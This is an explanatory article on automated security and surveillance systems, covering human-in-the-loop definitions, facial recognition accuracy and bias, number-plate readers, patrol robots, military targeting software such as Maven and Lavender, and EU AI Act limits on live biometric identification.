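# Automated security systems: who controls AI-driven surveillance and force, and how they can be checked

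## What automated security systems are and who runs them

An automated security system uses sensors and software to guard, watch or act against people with little or no human work at one or more steps. Examples include a motion detector wired to a siren, a camera network that compares faces in a station with a list of wanted people, a robot that patrols a car park at night, and a shipboard gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could. Armed forces, police, border agencies, schools, companies and landlords run such systems. Many only watch, but some can also apply force, from pepper gel to explosives.

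Automation need not involve artificial intelligence. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as any function that a device carries out independently and that a human used to perform. A forty-year-old burglar alarm meets that definition. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist (the people or vehicles a system looks for) as the camera films them. It fits the definition less well, because no guard ever did that for every face in a station. Rules written for human guards may not mention it.

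### Five steps at a fence

For example, a warehouse yard might have a fence with cameras on its posts and a wheeled robot that patrols inside. When somebody climbs over at night, the cameras detect heat and movement (sense). A guard or software classifies the shape as a stranger rather than a fox or a late employee (identify). A person or a software rule then decides whether to ignore the stranger, send the robot or call the police (decide). If sent, the robot drives over and plays a warning or, if it is an armed model, releases pepper gel (act). A log stores the footage, alert and commands, with times (record).

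The five-step scheme comes mostly from research on how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that automation can apply to four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Recording is an addition to their list, because people who were not present need a log to check the other four steps. Roboticists often use a shorter scheme. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, adopts the common definition of a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. For security work, "thinks" is too broad because it combines analysis with decision. It covers both mistaking an employee for a burglar, which is an error of analysis, and sending an armed robot at a harmless burglar, which is an error of decision. Different people may be at fault for these errors.

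| Step | What a guard does | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Watches monitors, walks the fence | Detecting motion, heat and sound along the whole fence |
| Identify | Judges whether the shape is an animal, an employee or an intruder | Classifying the shape, reading a number plate, matching a face with a watchlist |
| Decide | Chooses whether to ignore, warn, send someone or call the police | Ranking alerts, proposing a response, or triggering one by rule |
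| Act | Goes to the spot, speaks to the person, uses force | Driving the robot, locking a gate, playing a warning, releasing gel |
| Record | Writes up the shift | Storing footage, alerts and commands |

An owner need not automate all five steps. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* says that a designer can automate the four functions of the older scheme together or independently. Software that proposes suspects, targets or actions and leaves the choice to a person is a decision-support system. The steps still depend on each other. The guard who decides sees only what the sensing and identifying software passed on, and if that software has labelled an employee "intruder", the guard starts from that label.

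### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human involvement by a person's place relative to "the loop", the cycle that runs from sensing to action. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguishes three degrees. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. In the yard, a single setting could determine whether the robot releases gel only after the guard presses a button, releases it after ten seconds unless the guard cancels, or releases it without any input from the guard, who reads about it in the morning.

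The US armed forces draw similar distinctions in different terms. Under the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons, which let people break off an engagement, as autonomous, even though they have a human on the loop. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify potential targets, prioritize them and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control of which targets to engage. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the semi-autonomous class with a human in the loop and the supervised class with a human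 on the loop. The article appeared in July 2026, after a White House memorandum had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the directive's wording may change.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, applies nearly the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. A landmine meets that test, but a robot that only steers itself does not. Neither does a remotely operated drone whose pilot makes every decision about targets, an example that Anews, a Turkish news outlet, used in November 2026. The ICRC adds that almost all autonomous weapons that militaries currently use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

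These definitions concern force, but the same three degrees apply to the other steps, and one system can have a different degree at each. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a flight simulator experiment in which twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and deal with targets. In one condition, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision on weapon release. In another, the computer released the weapon too. Pilots who did everything by hand tracked significantly worse than pilots with either kind of help, and the two automated conditions also differed from each other. The sample was small and the setting simulated, but the result suggests that software can considerably reduce a pilot's work while the pilot still decides whether to fire.

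A patrol robot covers the same range in a single shift. Isaacs and colleagues describe how an operator may steer it by remote control, send it to a location and keep watch over it, or set it to patrol unsupervised. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on which part of the yard's security system is meant. On an ordinary night, nobody checks the output of the cameras and classifying software, the robot follows its own route but a guard can recall it, and someone must press a button to use the gel.

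In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if the process includes steering and choosing to switch the system on, but is on the loop, just monitoring, if it covers only speed and distance. Similarly, the guard who arms the robot at dusk is in the loop if the process begins then, and perhaps out of it if the process begins when the climber lands. DiNapoli also objects that "in the loop" sets no threshold for how much the human must do. Naming the exact step ("a person approves each release of gel") clears up most of the confusion about where the loop begins. It does not show that the person approving knew anything useful, and Human Rights Watch already counted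 weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop.

A system's degree of autonomy may also depend more on policy than on engineering. Just Security gives the example of US company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone but which users reportedly operate with a person making the final decision on each attack. An inspector could not tell from the hardware alone whether a person makes that decision, because it may depend on a setting or a standing order, and someone can change either overnight.

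### Owners and their authority

The same fence, cameras and robot could guard an army depot, a border post or a block of flats, but the right to use them would come from a different source in each case.

An army acts on its state's authority, through a chain of command, and in armed conflict international humanitarian law limits whom and what it may attack. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge for themselves whether it is lawful and cannot leave that judgement to a machine. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a US memorandum of 30 September 2026 that sets out a plan to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still a proposal, and Congress may have to grant some of its powers.

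Statutes generally give police and border agencies the power to stop, search, arrest and use force, and in many countries a judge must approve more intrusive searches or surveillance. Agencies also set internal rules, which are easier to undo. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the country's border and immigration agencies, has a policy that forbids arrests and searches based solely on AI output. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a September 2026 revision allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions, but not the law.

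Schools, companies and landlords mostly rely on their control of the premises, which lets them film their own ground, set conditions for entry and tell people to leave, within the limits of privacy, employment and tenancy law. This control does not give them police powers. A private guard's right to use force is generally close to that of any other citizen, and using a robot does not expand it. Public schools are harder to classify because they are state bodies but manage their buildings much as a private owner would.

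### Owner, operator and supplier

The owner is the body that holds the system, the operator runs it from day to day, and the supplier is the company that builds or hosts it. At the warehouse these could easily be three parties: a logistics firm that wants its yard guarded, a contract guard at the screen, and a robotics company that leases out the robot and stores its footage. Under a lease the supplier keeps legal title to the robot, but the logistics firm still counts as the owner here because it holds the robot and put it in the yard.

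One company can also take on more than one role. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that Knightscope, the company with the most US security-robot contracts in the article's count, bought a guard firm in 2026 to sell robots and human guards together, which would make it both supplier and operator. In government, the roles can be widely separated, with an agency holding the legal powers and a company providing the surveillance. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract in September 2026 for services that would enable the monitoring of one million people.

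Each party also knows something the others may not. The supplier knows how the software works, the operator knows what was on the screen, and the owner knows why the system was there. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, warns that an investigation into a wrongful killing could be blocked if the company claims trade secrecy or if the company and the police blame each other.

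### Why owners automate, and what critics fear

Opponents of these systems describe their appeal in much the same way as buyers do. Human Rights Watch lists fewer personnel, less risk to a force's own soldiers and quicker response. Speed is the deciding factor against an incoming missile, because a person may have time to cancel a shot but hardly enough to approve each one. Police departments care more about safety. Isaacs and colleagues note that a remotely controlled robot can approach a barricaded suspect while officers stay out of danger.

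Private owners are drawn to automated security because it could reduce staffing and costs. 404 Media reports that US security guards earn about $40,000 a year on average and that one airport's proposed robot lease was priced at $21,000. Staffing a post around the clock takes a little over four full-time guards, or roughly $170,000 a year in wages. This comparison makes the robot look better than it is, because it cannot calm an argument or handle much that its designers did not foresee. 404 Media found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, of which at least 13 had ended. The count is incomplete because it relies on news coverage and contact with contract holders, and it is weak evidence about cameras or alert software. It does suggest that many buyers of patrol robots did not get what they paid for.

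Critics worry about both surveillance and the use of force. Isaacs and colleagues expect mobile robots with cameras and analytics to spread police surveillance, and they warn that biased software and uneven deployment could deepen racial disparities. The main fear about force is that machines will misjudge people. Human Rights Watch argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, because that requires understanding the person's intentions. In separate work on policing, it argues that a machine would also struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and critics also worry that a ruler with emotionless robots would not have to fear such a refusal.

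Advocates and critics disagree most directly about the effect of distance. Advocates say a machine would be less likely to harm civilians because it has no fear or anger. EFF thinks remote force would make police violence more frequent, because an officer miles away knows less about the scene, has fewer chances to calm the situation and may feel less for the person on the screen. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side supports its claim here with measurements. The effect may well differ between a bomb-disposal robot at a siege and an armed drone over a crowd.

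### Who starts it, who stops it, who answers

The same three questions about control apply to every automated security system: who can start it, who can stop it, and who is accountable for what it does. These may be three different people.

The warehouse manager arms the robot at dusk, but whoever adds a former employee's face to the watchlist, perhaps weeks earlier, also helps start the robot's response to that person. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* uses "invocation authority" for control over when automation takes on a task, and notes that a person, a computer or both together can hold it. The ICRC points out that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. For the warehouse, that means the manager has to think at dusk about everyone who might come over the fence before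 dawn.

Stopping an automated security system takes authority, a working control and enough time. The guard may be able to recall the robot but have no power over the watchlist. A supplier that hosts the software may be able to shut down the whole yard from another country, even if the owner objects. Under the Pentagon's definition, operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. A cancel button that works only after the gel has left the nozzle can't protect the person in front of it. Cases like this are central to much of the debate about "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that people must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force.

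Answering for a system means explaining any harm it does, taking the blame and paying compensation. Human Rights Watch considered whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot itself could be held responsible for an unlawful attack by a fully autonomous weapon, and found none of these options satisfactory. Philosophers and lawyers call this problem a responsibility gap. In the yard, responsibility could fall on the manager who armed the robot, the guard who did not press cancel, the company that wrote the software, or the logistics firm whose name is on the gate. The logistics firm is probably the easiest to find and sue, though it may have understood the robot least.

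## How surveillance data become alerts and target lists

The guard in the warehouse yard starts from a label that software has given a stranger. Live facial recognition is the clearest example of how software produces such labels, because police forces publish how many faces they scan and how many mistakes they notice. Number-plate networks and military targeting software use different data, but they also compare, score and sort it.

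### From a face to an alert

Police first decide whom to look for. British forces compile a watchlist for each facial recognition deployment and typically discard it afterwards, according to LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. London's main force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), logged every deployment from January to mid-October in *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Its watchlists had about 16,800 entries in the first week and about 18,500 in the last.

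The software then searches each video frame for faces. This step can fail if the light is poor, the head is turned or the face covers too few pixels. The installer of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, had to capture images with 80 pixels between a passer-by's eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Bedroq wins £263K contract for Met Police fixed facial recognition cameras*.

Next, a neural network converts each face into a template, which is a list of numbers. The supplier trains the network so that photographs of the same person produce more similar lists than photographs of different people. The software compares the template with every template on the watchlist and calculates a similarity score for each pair. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The smaller the angle, the higher the score. If 20,000 people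 walk past a camera in an afternoon and the watchlist holds 18,000 templates, the software makes 360 million comparisons, so even very rare errors will eventually occur.

The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it produces an alert. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. The Met's log lists a threshold of 0.64 for every deployment. After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Met says it immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by the system does not match.

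Suppliers score face matches on different scales, so the same threshold can be strict on one system and lax on another. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Nobody can work out how likely an alert is to be right without also knowing how many wanted people are in the crowd, which the score does not reflect.

### How many alerts are correct

Testers measure two rates, which Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* defines. The true positive identification rate is the share of watchlisted people in the video whom the system correctly identifies. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist whom it wrongly identifies. Call them *d* and *f*. If *N* people walk past and *w* of them are on the watchlist, then:

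share of alerts that are correct = (*w* × *d*) ÷ (*w* × *d* + (*N* − *w*) × *f*)

In a hypothetical crowd of 50,000 people, 10 are wanted. A system detects 90% of them and raises one false alert per 5,000 other people. It produces 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 47% of its alerts are correct, even though it wrongly flags only 0.02% of the people who aren't wanted. With one wanted person in the same crowd, the share of correct alerts falls to about 8%, and with 100 it rises to about 90%. The same software gives different results because the proportion of wanted people in the crowd, called the base rate, has changed.

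British police now report far fewer false alerts than one per 5,000 faces scanned. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Met's figures for the year to September 2025: more than three million faces scanned, 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged and spoke to the others for under five minutes. Officers confirmed 17 of the 2,878 alerts in the Met's 2026 log as false, or about one in 170. In 2020, 87.5% of the force's alerts were false, according to South West Londoner.

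The British Transport Police, who guard the railways, had very different results with live facial recognition at London stations. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology, but Liang (2026) reports similar results from a later stage in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*: more than 500,000 faces scanned, £320,000 spent, one false match and no arrests directly from the system. One error in half a million faces is a very low false positive rate, but every alert was still wrong, apparently because nobody the system could recognise from the watchlist came past.

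| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50,000 | about 19 | about 10 | 53% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Western Australia, 2026 trial | over 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 3.8% |
| Met, four west London sites, 30–31 August 2026 | about 293,000 | 221 | 1 | 0.5% |

The Australian figures come from *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. It also gives the rate that the police there publish, 0.0009%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This rate measures how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs the figure in the last column of the table instead. The Met also divides by the number of faces, so its log records a false alert rate of 0.01% for 9 January in Croydon, when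 one of nine alerts was false.

A few rows of the log also do not add up, and on 1 October somebody entered a rate a hundred times too low. More seriously, the log records only alerts, so it cannot show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. To measure that, testers have to add people's photographs to the list and then send those people past the camera.

Arrest totals also need careful interpretation, because a correct alert may not lead to an arrest. Watchlists include people whom police only want to check, such as sex offenders under court conditions. In Brixton on 27 February, 25 alerts led to 12 arrests, and officers took no action on 10. Some forces also count arrests that the cameras did not cause. Suffolk Constabulary reported four arrests across three operations in August 2026, but two came during a deployment with no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition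 rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions that result from live facial recognition. It also reports the Home Office's claim that crime fell around Croydon while the fixed cameras were there. The cameras may have helped, but the fall is weak evidence of that without a comparison to similar places that had no cameras.

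### Differences between demographic groups

In 2023, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the NEC software that the Met uses. It searched faces against a list of 178,000 people and found no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, and eight between 0.60 and 0.62. There were more at 0.58 and 0.56, and black subjects had significantly more than white or Asian subjects, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The NPL later tested Corsight's Apollo 4 and found no statistically significant differences between groups at 55 and 63, two of the three thresholds it examined for fairness. Whether the software performs equally across groups therefore depends partly on the threshold, which the police choose.

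Street results are harder to interpret. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the share was half, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about one time in 18, and less often if the share was lower. The deployment log does not record ethnicity, so outsiders cannot use it to check the force's claim.

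The largest measured gap is in retrospective facial recognition, where police search stored photographs for a face from a crime scene. British police make about 25,000 such searches a month against some 19 million custody images on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database runs a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has updated several times since. In the test, when the right person was in the database, the software returned that person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. At a lower setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects,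 according to NPL figures quoted in Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and their national council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced successful matches as well as false ones. Forces then argued against the change, according to documents reported in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that the council told chief constables of the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold again later that month. The UK's data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the problem only a year later.

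The government plans to offer police forces a replacement, Idemia's software, in 2027. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL's test of this software reports that some settings combine high accuracy with no significant difference between groups.

### From a wrong match to a stop or an arrest

In February 2024 a Metropolitan Police camera matched Shaun Thompson with a watchlist photograph of his brother. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. An officer had looked at the alert, as the procedure requires, but an officer may not notice a false match between brothers because they can look alike.

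Retrospective searches have led to worse outcomes. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had first made their own visual assessment, but acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. In the United States, Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after a search falsely tied her to bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, according to her lawyers. In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, counted her case as the fourteenth publicly known wrongful arrest of this kind in the country. The true number is probably higher, since suspects may never learn that police used a face search.

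Part of the difference comes from how the searches work. A live alert concerns someone police already want, and that person is present and can show documents. A retrospective search of 19 million faces returns people who resemble an unidentified suspect, and the real culprit may not be among them. Police then need other evidence that one of these people committed the crime. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that officers instead treated candidates from a search as sufficient grounds for arrest.

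### Number plates, drones and patrol robots

A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, converts the plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Newer cameras also record make, colour and features such as a roof rack. The system compares the plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. It usually keeps the other readings too; British police hold them for up to a year. An investigator can look up where a car was last month, or which cars passed two crime scenes. When agencies share their readings, an officer can search drivers' movements across a whole country.

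Evidence that licence plate readers reduce crime is thin. Lum, Hibdon, Cave and colleagues (2011), in *License plate reader (LPR) police patrols in crime hot spots*, randomly assigned crime hot spots in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions to patrols with plate readers or to ordinary policing. They found no deterrent effect on crime in general or on particular offences such as car theft. They tested a few readers on patrol cars, so the result is weak evidence about today's dense networks of fixed cameras, which may do more to solve crimes than to prevent them.

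Some US police departments now send a drone ahead of officers when an emergency call comes in. Chula Vista, California, began doing so in 2018. A remote pilot flies the drone to the address and streams video to the officers on their way. Departments commonly report that the drone gets there first. This is plausible, but the figures mostly come from the departments themselves, and seeing the scene sooner doesn't necessarily mean helping sooner. The video would be useful if it saved officers an unnecessary trip or showed them that a reported gun was a cigarette lighter. Controlled studies of such effects, or of effects on crime, are hard to find. The drone also films whatever lies along its route. Mehrotra and Marx (2024), in WIRED's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here*, analysed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights and found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were more exposed to them and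 that about one flight in ten had no clearly stated purpose.

Patrol robots carry similar sensors at ground level. Knightscope's K5 combines all-round video with thermal imaging, number-plate reading and an intercom, and can detect nearby wireless devices. Its recording largely duplicates that of fixed cameras, and it mainly adds a visible presence and a help button. In 2019 NBC News reported that a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the help button to report a fight and got no help, because the robot's calls went to Knightscope and not to the police. New York's police ended a trial of a K5 in the Times Square subway station after a few months. These cases and the abandoned deployments counted by 404 Media make a poor record, but nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether the robots reduce crime.

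### Joining records and ranking people

Data fusion combines records of cars, phones and faces, such as plate readings, phone records and custody photographs, into one account of a person. Matching these records is hard because they don't all carry the same reliable identity number, names have several spellings, people move house and families share phones.

*A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) gave the classic method for deciding whether two records belong to the same person. For each field, such as surname or date of birth, the analyst estimates the probability *m* that two records of the same person agree and the probability *u* that records of two different people agree. Agreement on the field multiplies the odds that the records belong to the same person by *m* ÷ *u*. If records of the same person agree on surname 90% of the time, and records of different people do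 so once in 1,000 pairs, a matching surname multiplies the odds by 900, while a mismatch lowers them. The software combines the results across fields and links the records if the combined result is above a threshold.

The base rate matters as much here as it does in a crowded street. An agency that compares 1,000 names with a million records makes a billion comparisons. If one in a million wrong pairs passes the threshold, the agency gets about 1,000 wrong links, an average of one per name.

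After linking the data, the system scores and ranks people. A model may give points for a suspicious contact, a journey or a shared address, often using weights learned from people the agency had already classified. The agency then works down the list. Someone always ranks highest, even when nobody on the list is dangerous, and where officers stop may reflect how many cases they have time for.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool of this kind called ELITE, built by the US data-analysis company Palantir. According to a January 2026 article by 404 Media, ELITE puts potential deportation targets on a map, opens a dossier on each and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. Its address sources include the federal health department. The score does not measure whether the person is deportable or whether the people who open the door are the ones in the dossier.

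### What Maven does at each step

Palantir's Maven Smart System does similar work for the US armed forces. It is a map-based decision-support system that covers all five steps from sensor to record but does not fire weapons itself.

Maven takes in satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles, ships or military equipment, and the software places these detections on a map beside the other data. An analyst can check a detection against older images and nominate it as a target. Different staff then use the software to confirm what the target is, review the legal position and choose a response. The software can propose which aircraft or gun to use, based on its distance from the target and the munitions it carries. Once a commander approves, Maven passes the target data to the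 unit that will attack. Afterwards, staff enter the assessed damage, which may put the target back in the queue.

The gains from automation are mostly in speed and staffing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had employed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not measure how often the targets were correct.

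The public accuracy figures are less impressive. Manson (2024), in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, reported that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. An officer at US Central Command also told her that software for recommending weapons and an order of attack had often done worse than human planners in an exercise. The models have probably improved since. But these figures are for recognizing tanks, which have a known shape. Deciding that a particular building is a command post or a particular man is a fighter depends much more on linked records and inference.

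### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'*, an article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described a system that scored nearly every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for people with similar features, such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often. The officers said that, at its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

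According to the same sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people early in the war and found that Lavender had classified about 90% of them correctly. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed would have had little or no connection with the armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review the whole list in about five working weeks. Other software signalled when a marked man had entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him.

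The Israeli military denied using an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Evidence published since then is consistent with parts of the sources' account. Human Rights Watch's September 2024 review of Israel's digital tools in Gaza drew on a public talk in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning method that starts from a few known members of a group and searches a population for similar people. The talk fits the sources' account and is hard to reconcile with the blanket denial, but it does not prove how the army used Lavender after October 2023. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and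 Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database of more than 47,000 named people whom the military considered fighters, so a named list on the reported scale exists. The database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025. No outside body is known to have checked the 10% error rate or the 20-second reviews. Both claims still rest on anonymous testimony, though from several people with direct experience.

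Even the 10% error rate depends on who counts as a militant. One source told Abraham that the developers had trained the system partly on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. If the sample check counted such people as correct identifications, the error rate would be higher under a stricter definition.

### How errors travel

Mistakes at each stage carry over to the next. If a name passes through three stages that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

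Some errors come from records that were once accurate but are now out of date. The UK's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that facial recognition searches included custody images police should already have deleted. Its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* links this problem to public confidence. A person whom police never charged can therefore remain a candidate in every future search. The data regulator audited the Met and could not confirm that investigators follow the retention rules for the photographs they search with, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. In a deadlier example, Abraham's sources said Lavender could mark someone who was using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas member. Press accounts of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, also point to outdated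 target data.

Other errors come from joining two accurate records that belong to different people or things. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held Brittney Gilliam and four children at gunpoint because a license plate reader had matched her car to a stolen Montana motorcycle with the same plate number. The camera had read the plate correctly and the theft report was genuine, but nobody had compared the state or the type of vehicle. The city later paid $1.9 million to settle the family's claim.

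Labels can hide how uncertain a match is. A score of 0.66 is reported as a "match", and the next officer's file calls the person a "suspect" and leaves out the score. A facial match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 users of the British police database in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. Inspectors found that some investigators acted on possible matches without seeking other evidence. ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan faces in the street. According to a member of Congress whom 404 Media quoted in 2025, ICE treats a match in the app as a definitive determination of a person's status, which an agent may put above a birth certificate.

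The article in Eurasia Review proposes asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects a person with the offence once the algorithm's suggestion is set aside. This test would catch many of these cases. There was apparently very little such evidence against Choudhury, who was arrested over a burglary in Milton Keynes based on a photograph and officers' own impressions of it.

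## Who may order surveillance, and of whom

Using facial recognition to find a wanted person in a crowd requires permission to film the street and permission to add the person's face to a watchlist. Different people often hold these two permissions and act under different rules. Permission can come from a judge's warrant, a statute, a city council vote, an agency's own policy or a private owner's decision.

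| Source | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | A judge | Sworn evidence about a particular person, place or thing | A fixed period, such as up to 45 days for a tracking device in a US federal case, renewable | The judge; a later court may also exclude the evidence |
| Statute | A legislature | Arguments about general need | Until repeal or an expiry date | The legislature, and courts that can strike down laws |
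| Council vote | City councillors | The agency's report on the technology, and public comment | Until the council changes its mind | The council, or voters in a referendum |
| Agency policy | Senior officials | The agency's own assessment | Until the agency rewrites it | The agency, or a court that finds the policy unlawful |
| Owner's decision | The owner or manager | Whatever the owner finds persuasive | As long as the owner likes | The owner, or a regulator enforcing privacy or consumer law |

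Of the five, only a warrant normally requires evidence about a particular target. The others mostly authorise a system and let its operators choose whom to look for, within any limits the rules set.

A government that revokes permission for surveillance may also have to enforce its decision. In August 2025 the city of Evanston, Illinois, moved to end its contract with Flock Safety, a large US supplier of number-plate cameras. Flock removed cameras and then reinstalled them without the city's consent, and Evanston sent a cease-and-desist letter. Regulators can also overrule private owners of surveillance systems. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

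### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act starts from a prohibition. Since February 2025, Article 5 has barred police from using real-time remote biometric identification, which mostly means live facial recognition, in places open to the public. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes three narrow exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
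- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious offence, such as murder or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law that permits it. A country may permit less than Article 5 does, or nothing at all. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though registration can wait in an emergency. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they also need approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 35* makes clear that each use needs its own approval, so police cannot get one approval for a year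 of deployments.

The approving body must have objective evidence or clear indications that the use is necessary and proportionate, and the use must be limited in time, place and the people it covers. *Prohibited AI Practices* explains that in an emergency, police may switch the system on first but must request approval within 24 hours. If the body refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Under the text that Prighter reproduces, officers may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted individual. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the output alone.

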